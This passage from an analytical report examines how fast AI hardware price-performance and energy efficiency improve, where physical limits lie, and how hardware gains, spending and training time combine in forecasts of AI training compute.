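But the period contains only a few generations of chips, and much of their gain came from shorter number formats and new matrix circuits. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise Huang's law for relying on a narrow set of recent designs. A doubling time based on these years may work well for a forecast to 2030, but extending it to 2060 requires assuming that designers will keep finding gains of similar size.

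The GPU years are the best compromise for a central estimate of AI compute, provided that the forecaster checks the result in the number format that developers use. The longer record is more useful for showing how much the rate can change. In Nordhaus's series, the doubling time in individual decades after 1945 ranged from 0.9 to 3.2 years.

### Whether growth is faster than exponential

Some writers think that any fixed doubling time is the wrong description. Nagy and colleagues tested this on Koh and Magee's data, which include only machines that set a record when they appeared. They fitted a curve whose doubling time can change steadily:

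doubling time in year t = 0.693 × (1 + λ(α + βt)) ÷ β

Here α and β set the level and initial slope. If λ is zero, the doubling time is constant and growth is exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, when predicted performance becomes infinite. Nagy and colleagues found a negative λ and rejected simple exponential growth for all six measures they tested, two of computation and four of data storage and transmission.

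However, two exponential trends joined at a break fitted the data about as well. They describe a slow era of mechanical calculators followed by a fast era of electronic computers, and they imply no further acceleration. The data did not show which description was right, even though the two lead to very different forecasts. Nagy and colleagues also cautioned that how well a curve fits past data is an unreliable guide to how well it predicts.

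The essay *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* argues that growth in price-performance will probably keep accelerating. Its author added AMD's RX 7600, a $270 graphics card from 2023, to a chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that begins in 1900. On the fitted curve, the doubling time had fallen to 0.93 years by 2023 and was still shrinking. If that curve continued, computation would become roughly a thousand times cheaper by 2030, compared with about ten times on an ordinary exponential trend. The author attributes slower measured growth to short periods of data, because each technology starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, and a fit to the GPU years misses the gain from whatever comes next.

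That explanation is reasonable as a warning about GPU data, but the curve has weak support. The author fitted it by eye and did not test it when a reader asked how it would have performed on past data. The essay claims that exponential forecasts made at any time in the last century would have been too low, but in Nordhaus's series, a forecast made in 1965 from the previous 20 years would have been about 20 times too high. His doubling times after 1945 do not shrink steadily either. By decade, they are 1.5, 1.6, 1.9, 3.2, 0.9 and 1.1 years.

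A former chip designer replied that progress was slowing. According to Wikipedia's list of hardware prices, a hundredfold gain took six years from 1997, nine years from 2003 and eleven years from 2012. However, AI Impacts had called an earlier version of the list dubious after spending half an hour trying to verify one entry.

Other readers pointed to the physical limits of transistors. The author answered that prices could fall even if chips did not get faster. That is true, but sellers cannot cut prices very far for long. The former chip designer noted that AMD, which makes the card on the chart, earned only $0.4 billion in operating income on $23 billion of revenue in 2023. Nvidia had much more room to cut prices, but it could give up its profit margin only once.

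Newer data also fall below the curve. The curve requires a gain of nearly eightfold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, while the fitted trend for the AI chips that companies bought gives about threefold. The comparison is loose because the chart uses consumer hardware, but the gap is large. A forecaster should still allow for a new technology that raises the rate, but making it the central case to 2030 would require evidence that such a technology is close to mass production.

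### Signs of a real break

A few flat years, like those from 2009 to 2011 for GPUs, do not show that a trend has ended. In Nordhaus's data, even the slow decade after 1975 was followed by the fastest one. A real break should appear in several number formats and in both rental and chip prices. It should last through more than one generation of products and have a cause that is unlikely to go away.

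Computer memory met several of these conditions. For about 20 years, manufacturers doubled the capacity of a DRAM chip (the main type of working memory) every 1.5 years. The doubling time rose to two years after 1998 and to four years between 2006 and 2010. Muehlhauser and Rieber found that growth in capacity per dollar had slowed as well. New generations of chips arrived more slowly, and engineers could point to worsening manufacturing difficulties.

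Choosing which years to extrapolate from is harder for hard drives. Their cost per gigabyte had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and were still fairly flat in 2014. The disruption was temporary, but it affected prices for long enough to look like a new trend. The shortage behind the 2026 rise in GPU rental prices could mislead forecasters in the same way.

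The safest test is to write down the forecast before the data arrive. A single miss after five years would prove little, because the forecasts from the two candidate rates would still differ by no more than the usual scatter between chips. Repeated misses are more informative, because if new generations arrive every two years and their errors are independent, five in a row would fall below a correct trend line only about 3% of the time.

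## What makes chips cheaper per operation and where the gains could stop

Chips have become cheaper per operation mainly because manufacturers fit more transistors on each chip and designers get more arithmetic out of each transistor. Both can still lower the cost, but physics limits how far. One published estimate puts the maximum energy efficiency of conventional chips at about 200 times that of Nvidia's H100, which leaves nearly eight doublings. The economic model *GATE* allows hardware efficiency to rise 100,000-fold, but much of that increase comes from comparing 4-bit operations with 16-bit ones and assuming much cheaper electricity.

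### Where the gains come from

The speed that a dollar buys depends on how much work each transistor does and what each transistor costs:

FLOP/s per dollar = FLOP/s per transistor ÷ price per transistor

Nvidia's V100 of 2017 and H100 of 2022 make a good comparison because their dies (the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits) are both about 815 square millimetres. According to Nvidia's specifications, the V100 has 21.1 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion. The H100 is about 8.2 times as fast in 16-bit matrix arithmetic. Fitting more transistors on the die accounts for a factor of 3.8, and a faster clock accounts for about 1.2. The remaining factor of 1.8 comes from circuits that do more arithmetic per transistor in each cycle.

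Higher density makes computation cheaper only if the cost of silicon rises more slowly than the number of transistors on it. According to figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies, used in a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and later rose. If that cost was constant between the V100 and the H100, the manufacturing cost of an operation fell only 2.2-fold in five years, halving every 4.5 years, which is slower than either candidate rate. The figures come from one firm and end in 2023, so they don't settle whether denser chips still save money.

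In 2022, the chip industry expected transistors to shrink slowly. Neighbouring transistor gates in that year's most advanced chips were about 48 nanometres apart (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*), and a 2022 industry roadmap projected a spacing of 38 nanometres by 2037. If transistors shrank by the same proportion in both directions, density would rise only 1.6-fold in 15 years. On-chip memory is harder to shrink than the circuits that calculate. In Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), on-chip memory quadrupled between 2017 and 2025, while 16-bit speed rose 50-fold (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*).

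More specialised circuits may allow chips to perform about ten times as many operations per transistor. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. If a third of the chip serves that arithmetic, it uses about 49,000 transistors per operation, while a bare 16-bit multiplier might need 4,800. Removing all the overhead would give the tenfold gain, but designers could do that only once. Tenfold is also optimistic, because a chip needs some of those transistors to move data and control the calculation.

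Google's experience suggests that specialising chips for AI brings the largest gains at the start. The basic design of its training chips has stayed the same since 2017, and Jouppi and colleagues attribute later gains mainly to larger and more numerous components. Chips built only for AI are also not always faster than GPUs. Google lists its third-generation TPU at 123 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about the same as the V100 GPU, although Asterisk credited it with two to four times the V100's speed.

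Packaging has recently raised the speed of a chip more than its speed per dollar. Nvidia's dies have nearly reached the largest size that chipmaking equipment can print, as Del Sozzo and colleagues explain, so in 2024 the company began joining two dies in one package. The B200 is 2.2 times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, but it uses roughly twice the silicon, and each of its dies is only about 11% faster than the H100's.

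Better packaging can still save money by letting manufacturers use smaller dies, so that each defect ruins less silicon. Keeping data inside a package also saves energy, since sending a bit off a chip takes 1 to 10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while sending it across the chip takes about 0.6.

Stacking transistors in layers would raise density without shrinking them. Asterisk forecast at least a tenfold gain from stacking and other packaging advances by 2030. But every layer adds manufacturing steps and heat, so density could rise much faster than operations per dollar. The fast memory in AI chips is already stacked, and it cost up to $120 per gigabyte in 2023, compared with about $3 for ordinary memory.

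None of these studies isolates the effect of production volume, but part of it comes from spreading development costs over more chips. A development cost of $2 billion would add $20,000 to the cost of each chip if the company sold 100,000 of them, and $1,000 if it sold two million. Doubling sales from there would save only another $500 per chip. Rapid growth can cancel such savings, because a new chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build, according to *GATE*.

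Lower profit margins are another one-time source of gains. A seller with a 75% margin could add at most two doublings by giving up all its profit. Cotra's list of improvements, which multiplied to a 144-fold gain, also relied heavily on changes that can happen only once.

### How fast energy efficiency has improved

The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) and to the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors used to run at lower voltages, which cut this energy steeply. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) explains that voltage has now almost stopped falling, but capacitance still falls with each generation. Energy efficiency therefore keeps improving, though shrinking transistors contributes less than it once did.

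Older studies found that hardware efficiency doubled roughly every three years. Epoch AI's 2023 study found a doubling time of 3.0 years for machine-learning GPUs, and Ho and colleagues cite 2.7 years for GPUs in 32-bit arithmetic. Studies of 16-bit arithmetic find faster improvement. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) finds that the energy per operation on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs fell by 31% a year. *CEO-DC* (2025) uses measured results from MLPerf, a set of standard AI training tasks, and *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) follows the most efficient supercomputers. The results, converted where necessary, are below.

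| Hardware | Period | Basis | Operations per joule double every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers in general | 1946–2000 | various | 1.5 years |
| Computers in general | after 2000 | various | 2.7 years |
| Nvidia's fastest data-centre GPU of each year, FP16 | 2007–2025 | peak speed | 1.6 years |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, FP16 | 2016–2024 | peak speed | 1.9 years |
| Google's training TPUs, 16-bit | 2017–2025 | peak speed | 2.1 years |
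| MLPerf training tasks | 2020–2025 | measured | 1.9 years |
| Most efficient supercomputers | 2013–2023 | measured | about 2.5 years |

The introduction of tensor cores contributed a lot to the fast 16-bit rates. In the data from *To Store or To Regenerate?*, the energy for a trillion operations fell from 14.14 joules on the P100 of 2016 to 1.28 on the A100 of 2020, an 11-fold gain in four years. Over the next four years it fell to 0.44 joules on the B200 of 2024, a 2.9-fold gain. Operations per joule in this series have doubled about every 2.6 years since 2020, and that rate is a better guide to the next decade than the average since 2016.

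Google's chips improved unevenly. Peak operations per watt rose only 6% from the TPU v4 in 2021 to the v5p in 2023, then 5.6-fold from the v5p to Ironwood in 2025. A factor of two in that second increase comes from counting 8-bit instead of 16-bit operations on Ironwood. Operating emissions per operation fell about 3.7-fold from the v5p to Ironwood, which suggests that the gain in actual use lies between the 16-bit and 8-bit figures.

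The MLPerf average of 23 months covers an even wider range. *CEO-DC* reports doubling times from 10 months for adapting a language model, Llama 2, to 69 months for training an image classifier, ResNet. These results reflect better software as well as better chips. Some also rest on only two or three rounds of the benchmark, so the average is rough.

### When power limits computation

Electricity is a small part of the cost of running an expensive chip. If one leaves out servers and buildings,

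cost per operation = chip price ÷ lifetime operations + electricity price × joules per operation

Ho and colleagues apply this reasoning to an H100 that costs $30,000 and runs for five years at 700 watts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $3,000. Free electricity would reduce the combined cost by only 9%. Operations per dollar of chip are therefore the more important rate for a buyer who can get as much power as it wants.

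If competition cut the price of the same H100 to $7,500, electricity's share of the combined cost would rise to 29%. But data from Del Sozzo and colleagues imply that 16-bit operations per watt grew by about 55% a year from 2007 to 2025, compared with 41% for operations per dollar. As long as operations per watt keep growing faster, the electricity bill will not overtake the price of the chips.

A shortage of power is a different problem from a high electricity bill. When a data centre has used all the power its grid connection can supply, more money for chips doesn't help, and its computing speed is

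FLOP/s = available power in watts × operations per joule

A data center with 100 megawatts for chips alone can get about 1.4 × 10²⁰ 16-bit FLOP/s from H100s or about 2.3 × 10²⁰ from B200s, 1.6 times as much. Because power limits how many chips it can run, halving their price would save the owner money but add no computation. The relevant doubling time for this data center is that of operations per joule.

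According to Jouppi and colleagues, large AI developers now usually find electricity for new data centres so hard to secure that chip designers value performance per watt above performance per dollar of total cost. Google has an interest in that comparison because it sells access to TPUs and promotes their efficiency. Still, a power shortage changes what a new chip is worth. Nvidia's Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, uses about 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts per chip, compared with about 1 kilowatt for the B200. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) concludes from this higher power draw that Rubin is not strictly better per joule. A buyer short of money could therefore gain more from such a chip than one short of power.

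Power limits usually last only until a developer can build new supply. Over several decades, developers can buy power plants as well as chips, so a long-range forecast should add the cost of power to the price of computation instead of treating today's grid connections as fixed.

### The physical limit for conventional chips

Almost all digital chips use CMOS, a way of building circuits from pairs of transistors. Ho and colleagues estimated the most operations per joule that CMOS could ever deliver. They started with 4-bit operations, because short numbers need the least energy, and added two losses:

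energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

Heat sets the lower limit on the energy of a switch. Random thermal motion can flip a transistor that holds too little energy, so a reliable switch needs far more than Landauer's limit, the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit. The study allows 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* gives a floor of about 100 times the typical thermal energy, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules at room temperature, which is within that range.

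The other ranges are just as wide. An operation might need 30 to 3,000 switches and the same number of wires, each 12.5 to 190 nanometres long, at 0.1 to 0.6 volts. The logarithmic midpoints of all the ranges give roughly equal losses in transistors and wires and a limit of about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. The study instead drew thousands of random combinations of values. The larger of the two losses mostly determines the limit in each combination, which lowers the central estimate to 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule.

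Comparing this 4-bit limit with the H100's efficiency requires converting it to 16 bits. The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The limit becomes 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². If efficiency doubles every 2.6 years from 2022, chips would reach this limit around 2042, or around 2034 if it doubles every 1.6 years.

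These dates are uncertain because one standard deviation in the estimate is a factor of five, which puts the remaining gain between about 40-fold and 1,000-fold. The study excludes optical chips, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible circuits, which recover most of the energy that ordinary circuits turn into heat. Any of these could pass the limit, but none is close to replacing conventional AI chips.

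*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum energy for CMOS chips at around 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation. It cites Ho and colleagues among its sources, but their central estimate is far lower, at about 3.4 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation and 0.2 for a 4-bit one. Nvidia's B300 already uses less than 100 femtojoules per operation in 4-bit arithmetic, performing 14,000 trillion operations a second on 1,100 watts, or about 79 femtojoules each.

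### Deriving GATE's ceiling

*GATE* turns the energy limit into a ceiling on hardware efficiency in three steps:

1. It rounds the CMOS limit to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule.
2. It assumes that electricity falls from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁸ joules. Multiplying the two figures gives 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, which the model rounds to 10²⁴.
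3. It spreads this total over a ten-year working life, which gives 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar.

The total in the second step equals the ceiling Cotra used in 2020. That ceiling is 16.6 doublings above *GATE*'s starting level of 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar. Hardware would reach it in 42 years if efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, or in 58 years if it doubled every 3.5 years.

The starting level in this calculation comes from the H100's 16-bit speed, but the limit in the first step is for 4-bit operations. *GATE* gives the 16-bit equivalent, about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, but does not use it for the ceiling. Using it would lower the ceiling 16-fold, removing 4 of the 16.6 doublings, or 10 years of growth at 2.5 years per doubling and 14 at 3.5. The table shows a smaller drop because it uses unrounded products except in the rows that repeat *GATE*'s own values.

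| Assumptions | Ceiling, FLOP per year per dollar | Years away at 2.5 years per doubling | Years away at 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE*'s default: 4-bit, 1 cent per kWh | 10²³ | 42 | 58 |
| 16-bit, 1 cent per kWh | 1.1 × 10²² | 34 | 47 |
| 16-bit, 10 cents per kWh | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 25 | 35 |
| Low end of *GATE*'s range | 10²¹ | 25 | 35 |
| High end of *GATE*'s range | 10²⁵ | 58 | 81 |

With 16-bit operations and today's electricity price, the ceiling is almost at the bottom of *GATE*'s range. A forecaster who expects training to use 4-bit arithmetic can keep the higher ceiling, but should then also start from a 4-bit speed. Either way, the distance to the ceiling would shrink.

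The starting level counts only the price of the chip, while the ceiling comes only from the price of electricity. Before rounding, the ceiling is the point where a dollar's worth of chips uses a dollar's worth of electricity over its life. Chips could still get cheaper after that, but even free chips would only halve the combined cost of chips and electricity. The energy limit therefore applies to the full cost of computation, so a series based only on chip prices could pass it.

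*GATE* acknowledges that multiplying the best possible energy efficiency by the lowest plausible electricity price may be too simple, because another bottleneck could stop progress sooner. This is one reason its range extends two orders of magnitude in each direction.

In *GATE*, hardware improvement slows continuously as it approaches the ceiling. The model multiplies the growth rate by the share of the distance that remains, measured in orders of magnitude. If nothing else changed, a doubling time that started at 2.5 years would lengthen to 3.5 years after 14 years. After 42 years, hardware would have improved about 1,450-fold, compared with about 100,000-fold if it had kept doubling every 2.5 years. In Cotra's model, by contrast, growth hardly slows until late in the century. Two forecasts with the same ceiling and initial growth rate can therefore differ greatly long before hardware reaches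 that ceiling, depending on how they assume growth slows.

### Whether research spending sets the pace

Forecasts with a fixed doubling time treat progress as something that happens with the passing of time. But companies pay for better chips through research, and they pay for research largely out of sales. On this view, an AI boom should speed up hardware progress and a slump should slow it down. *GATE* expresses the idea in an equation. Leaving the ceiling aside,

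growth rate of hardware efficiency = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

where H is hardware efficiency, I is yearly research spending and θ is a constant that matches the equation to current growth. The exponent λ determines how much extra spending helps, and φ determines how much harder progress becomes as chips improve. The default values are 0.14 for λ and 0.0769 for φ, with initial spending of $100 billion a year.

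With these values, increasing research spending tenfold raises the growth rate by 38%, which shortens a 2.5-year doubling time to 1.8 years. Cutting spending to a tenth lengthens it to about 3.5 years. A spending boom followed by a severe slump could produce both the fast rates of recent years and the slower candidate rate, a 3.5-year doubling time, even if the underlying technology never changed.

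The counter-argument is that each gain requires more research spending than the last. In *GATE*, research spending has to rise by about 46% for every doubling of hardware efficiency to keep the pace constant. At a 2.5-year doubling time, that is 16% a year. Spending that started at $100 billion a year would reach about $2.1 trillion after 20 years and $9.6 trillion after 30, compared with world output of about $110 trillion at the start. Chip companies could manage this for a decade or two if their sales grew as fast, but it is much harder to imagine over the fifty years of a long-range forecast.

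If spending stopped growing, progress would slow gradually under the default values, with the doubling time rising from 2.5 years to 3.0 after ten years and 3.5 after about 19. With φ at 1, the most pessimistic value in *GATE*'s range, the doubling time would exceed nine years after a decade of flat spending. The claim that progress would nearly stop without ever-growing budgets is therefore consistent with the model only if returns diminish much more steeply than they do by default.

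The evidence for these values is thin. The estimate of λ is based on a study of Stockfish, a chess program, and adjusted because money doesn't translate directly into research effort. The estimate of φ also uses GPU data from 2006 to 2022. Chip sales and research budgets mostly grew in those years, so it is hard to separate the effect of spending from the effect of time. The $100 billion figure is extrapolated from the budgets of a few large companies and could be ten times too high or too low.

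Delays also make the boom's effect hard to measure. Designing, making and installing an AI chip takes two to three years, according to Jouppi and colleagues, and new manufacturing methods usually take longer. Many chips that companies bought in 2023 and 2024 therefore came from research that began before the boom. A slump would likewise take years to affect new products. It would not end all funding for better transistors, because phones and other electronics use them too.

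## How much of the growth in AI compute depends on hardware efficiency

Hardware efficiency accounted for about a quarter or less of the recent growth in the compute used to train the largest AI models. Most of the rest came from higher spending. Switching from a 2.5-year to a 3.5-year doubling time moves a five-year projection by only a few months as long as spending keeps growing quickly, but it can delay a milestone by a decade once spending slows.

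### Training compute before and after 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone AI models, the earliest from 1952. In its main fit for the period before 2010, which rests on only 19 models, training compute doubled about every 21 months, with a range of 17 to 29. By the usual long-run measures, computation per dollar doubled about every 19 months over the same period, so cheaper computers could have supplied nearly all of the growth without bigger budgets.

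After 2010, the doubling time of training compute fell to about six months. No measure of hardware efficiency has improved nearly that fast, so developers must have bought more chips or used them for longer. From late 2015, a few companies also trained much larger models, starting with the Go program AlphaGo. The compute used to train these larger models doubled about every ten months, but Sevilla and colleagues had only 16 of them and were not confident that they formed a separate trend.

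That jump may explain why earlier estimates disagreed so much. Amodei and Hernandez found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018, while Lyzhov found one of more than two years for 2018 to 2020. A trend line fitted to a few models looks too steep if it ends just after the jump and too flat if it starts there.

AI compute continued to grow fast. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* (2024) put the growth at four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November 2026, gives fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

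### Spending, chips and training time

Epoch AI attributes this growth to more chips, longer training and better chips. The budget for chips determines how many a developer can buy, so

training compute = chip budget × (FLOP/s ÷ chip price) × utilisation × training time

The chip budget here is the full purchase price of the chips. Epoch AI's training costs already rise with the length of a run, so multiplying them by the length of the run would count training time twice.

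Training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. With compute growing fivefold a year, this implies that operations per dollar are growing 1.43-fold a year, doubling every 1.9 years. This is close to the 1.49-fold yearly gain that Epoch AI has measured for AI chips since 2023. In logarithmic terms, rising costs account for 78% of the growth in compute, and rising operations per dollar account for 22%. The split is approximate because the series cover different years, and the 22% includes any change in utilisation.

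None of these rates isolates the effect of longer training runs, but that effect is limited. Lengthening runs from three months to twelve would double training compute twice. If that happened over five years, it would add 0.4 doublings a year, as much as hardware that doubles in efficiency every 2.5 years. A third doubling would require a two-year run, and better chips and methods would probably make the model outdated before it was finished.

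Hardware efficiency matters more for the total supply of AI compute than for the largest training runs. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A 1.49-fold yearly gain in performance per dollar would account for 44% of the growth since 2024, measured on a logarithmic scale.

### Earlier forecasts compared with the data

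Cotra's hardware forecast came close to the measured rate, but her forecast of AI progress was much too slow. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that in 2025 John Crox checked Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which builds on Cotra's, against Epoch AI's data and projections. The version that Open Philanthropy published multiplies software quality, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent to get "effective compute". If better algorithms halve the operations needed for a given result, effective compute doubles.

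The table shows the yearly growth factors in that account. The forecast for physical compute is the forecast total divided by the forecast for algorithms.

| | Forecast | Epoch AI's data and projections |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Algorithms account for about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Cotra relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Even without that adjustment, her estimate of algorithmic progress would have been only 1.7-fold a year.

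Hardware contributed much less. Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time equals growth of 32% a year, while Crox took a range of 35% to 60% from Epoch AI's figures. Using 60% would have removed less than a fifth of the error in effective compute.

Crox's own calculations differ from this account in three ways. They put growth in effective compute at about 12-fold a year, against 2.5-fold in Davidson's original model. Crox describes hardware efficiency in that model as growing very slowly, so Cotra deserves more of the credit for a good hardware forecast. Faster growth in compute and algorithms moved Davidson's date for full automation only from 2040 to late 2034, and Crox got to about 2030 by also assuming that AI systems could already automate a small share of AI research, which lowered the compute required for the rest.

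*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also says that Cotra's and Davidson's spending forecasts were close. Cotra's cannot stay close for long after 2025, because she expected spending on the largest training run to double only every two to two and a half years from then on. If costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, they would be about a hundred times her forecast after five years. Over the same period, hardware efficiency would differ by a factor of only 1.5 between the 2.5-year and 3.5-year doubling times.

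### A spending boom and a slow period

If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it doubles 1.85 times a year. Hardware efficiency that doubles every 2.5 years accounts for 0.40 of those doublings, or 22% of the growth on a log scale. With a doubling time of 3.5 years, it accounts for 0.29, or 15%.

If hardware efficiency doubles every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5, and the other sources of growth stay the same, training compute after five years is lower by a factor of 1.5. With compute growing 3.6-fold a year, the slower projection is only about four months behind. A developer could close the gap by spending 1.5 times as much in the fifth year as it otherwise would.

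The result changes if spending growth later slows to 3% a year, as it might once AI takes up a stable share of the economy. Spending would then add 0.04 doublings a year. A further thousandfold increase in compute would take about 23 years with a 2.5-year hardware doubling time and 30 years with a 3.5-year doubling time, compared with a little over five years during the boom.

A compute shortfall from the boom also takes longer to make up once spending slows. Making up a factor of 1.5 takes four months at 3.6-fold annual growth, but in the slow period it takes 1.3 years at the faster hardware rate and 1.7 years at the slower one. The hardware rate in the 2020s therefore matters more to a forecast if AI reaches the level of compute in question after spending slows.

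The share of growth that hardware supplies in each case is as follows.

| Growth in compute | Doublings per year | Hardware's share at 2.5 years | Hardware's share at 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier language models since 2020 | 2.32 | 17% | 12% |
| Milestone models of ordinary size, 2010–2022 | 2.11 | 19% | 14% |
| Worked example, 3.6-fold a year | 1.85 | 22% | 15% |
| AI chips sold each quarter since 2024 | 1.32 | 30% | 22% |
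| Largest models, 2015–2022 | 1.21 | 33% | 24% |
| Spending growth of 3% a year | 0.44 or 0.33 | 90% | 87% |

### An uncertain date for the slowdown

The date when spending slows is uncertain. In 2022, Epoch AI simulated 10,000 paths for training compute. In these paths, growth starts at the fast rate seen since 2010 and slows towards the older doubling time of about 20 months. Each path has its own reversion date, when training compute stops outgrowing hardware efficiency by a wide margin. These dates come from three scenarios, which Epoch AI weighted by judgment.

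| Scenario | Years for the price of computation to fall tenfold | Extra years from specialised chips | Years of fast growth from 2022 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 12 | – | 8 | 75% |
| Middle | 7 | 3 | 12 | 20% |
| Optimistic | 4 | 6 | 18 | 5% |

Slower hardware progress brings the reversion date forward because developers have to pay for more of the growth. If compute doubles twice a year and hardware efficiency doubles every T years, spending must double 2 − 1/T times a year. Leaving out the extra years from specialised chips, spending doubles about 14 times in all three scenarios, a rise of roughly 15,000-fold. With the same limit on spending, fast growth would last 8.6 years if hardware efficiency doubles every 2.5 years and 8.1 years if it doubles every 3.5, so the choice between these rates moves the reversion date by only about seven months.

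Growth slows gradually in the simulation. With R as the reversion date, the growth rate in year t is

g(t) = g_fast^w(t) × g_slow^(1 − w(t))

w(t) = exp(−(t − 2022)² ÷ (2 × (R − 2022)²))

The weight w starts at 1, which gives the fast rate, and falls towards 0. Epoch AI says w is one half at the reversion date, but the formula gives 0.61 at that date and takes 18% longer to reach one half. In the pessimistic scenario, w reaches one half after 9.4 years instead of 8.

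The median projection for the largest training run is about 10^28.7 FLOP in 2030 and 10^35.3 FLOP in 2050. The 2050 interval spans about seven orders of magnitude, from 10^31.8 to 10^38.9 FLOP. Hardware efficiency gains from 2022 to 2050 differ by about one order of magnitude between the 2.5-year and 3.5-year doubling times.

In the slow phase of the simulation, compute doubles every 20 months, which is faster than a forecaster should expect at either candidate rate of hardware improvement. To sustain that pace, spending would have to grow by 15% a year if hardware efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, or by 24% a year if it doubled every 3.5 years. Over thirty years, spending would increase about 64-fold in the first case and 690-fold in the second. Epoch AI acknowledged that compute would probably take substantially longer to double once budgets grew only as fast as the economy. If spending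 grew by 3% a year, compute would double every 27 months at the faster hardware rate and every 37 months at the slower one.

### The case for a slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov (2025) makes a similar argument in *Slowdown After 2028*, based on the cost of individual training systems. His figures are for 16-bit arithmetic and include the cost of buildings and networking as well as chips.

| Year | Training system | Peak FLOP/s | Cost |
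|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7 × 10¹⁸ | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028, if the trend continues | – | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030, if the trend continues | – | – | $770 billion |

The first three systems imply that computing speed grows about 3.55-fold a year. Nesov considers a budget of $140 billion barely plausible for 2028 and one of $770 billion out of reach in 2030, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. When budgets stop rising, growth falls to the rate of improvement in operations per dollar, which he puts at 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would become about 2,000 times as fast between 2022 and 2028, and at the slower rate, repeating that gain would take until about 2050.

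Nesov's rate of 1.4-fold per year means a doubling every 2.1 years, faster than both candidates. With a 2.5-year doubling time, the second 2,000-fold gain would take 27 years and arrive around 2055. Changing only the doubling time, to 3.5 years, would extend that to 38 years and delay the gain until around 2066.

Flat budgets are an extreme assumption, and Nesov relaxed it in reply to comments. He noted that the richest technology companies of 2025 could afford three to four times as much capital spending, adjusted for inflation, as the largest projects of the dot-com bubble. A similar rise by 2050 would add about 10% a year to AI budgets. Compute would then grow about 1.55-fold a year, and the second 2,000-fold gain would come earlier, in 2045. With the same budget growth, hardware efficiency doubling times of 2.5 and 3.5 years would put that gain in about 2048 and 2054, respectively.

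Developments since then support Nesov's forecast for 2026 better than his forecast for 2028. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known AI data centre had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, while Nesov's 2026 system equals about 1.1 million. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Nesov's 2028 system would need about 15 million, although a developer could spread a training run over several sites. In a later comment, Nesov thought data centres on that scale were more likely between 2029 and 2031.

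Projections of training compute can also go wrong quickly. He estimates that the frontier models trained in 2024 used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly four times Epoch AI's 2022 median projection for 2025 and about twice the upper end of its interval.

One commenter objected that steady hardware progress requires ever more research spending, so if spending on chips levelled off, chip companies' research budgets would too, and progress might nearly stop. *GATE*'s default values imply a much milder slowdown. Another commenter did not expect AI progress to slow visibly until 2031 or 2032, because developers would need time to make full use of the systems they had already built.

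### Counting chips instead of dollars

A reader who replied to Nesov proposed a forecast without prices:

training compute = FLOP/s per mm² of chip × mm² produced × share used × training time

The area produced is the total area of AI chips that factories make worldwide, and the share is the part of it that one training run uses. For the three years from 2025, the reader expected computing speed per unit of area to grow 1.35-fold a year, area 1.65-fold and the share 1.5-fold. If training time stayed constant, these rates together would increase compute about 3.3-fold a year, close to Nesov's figure.

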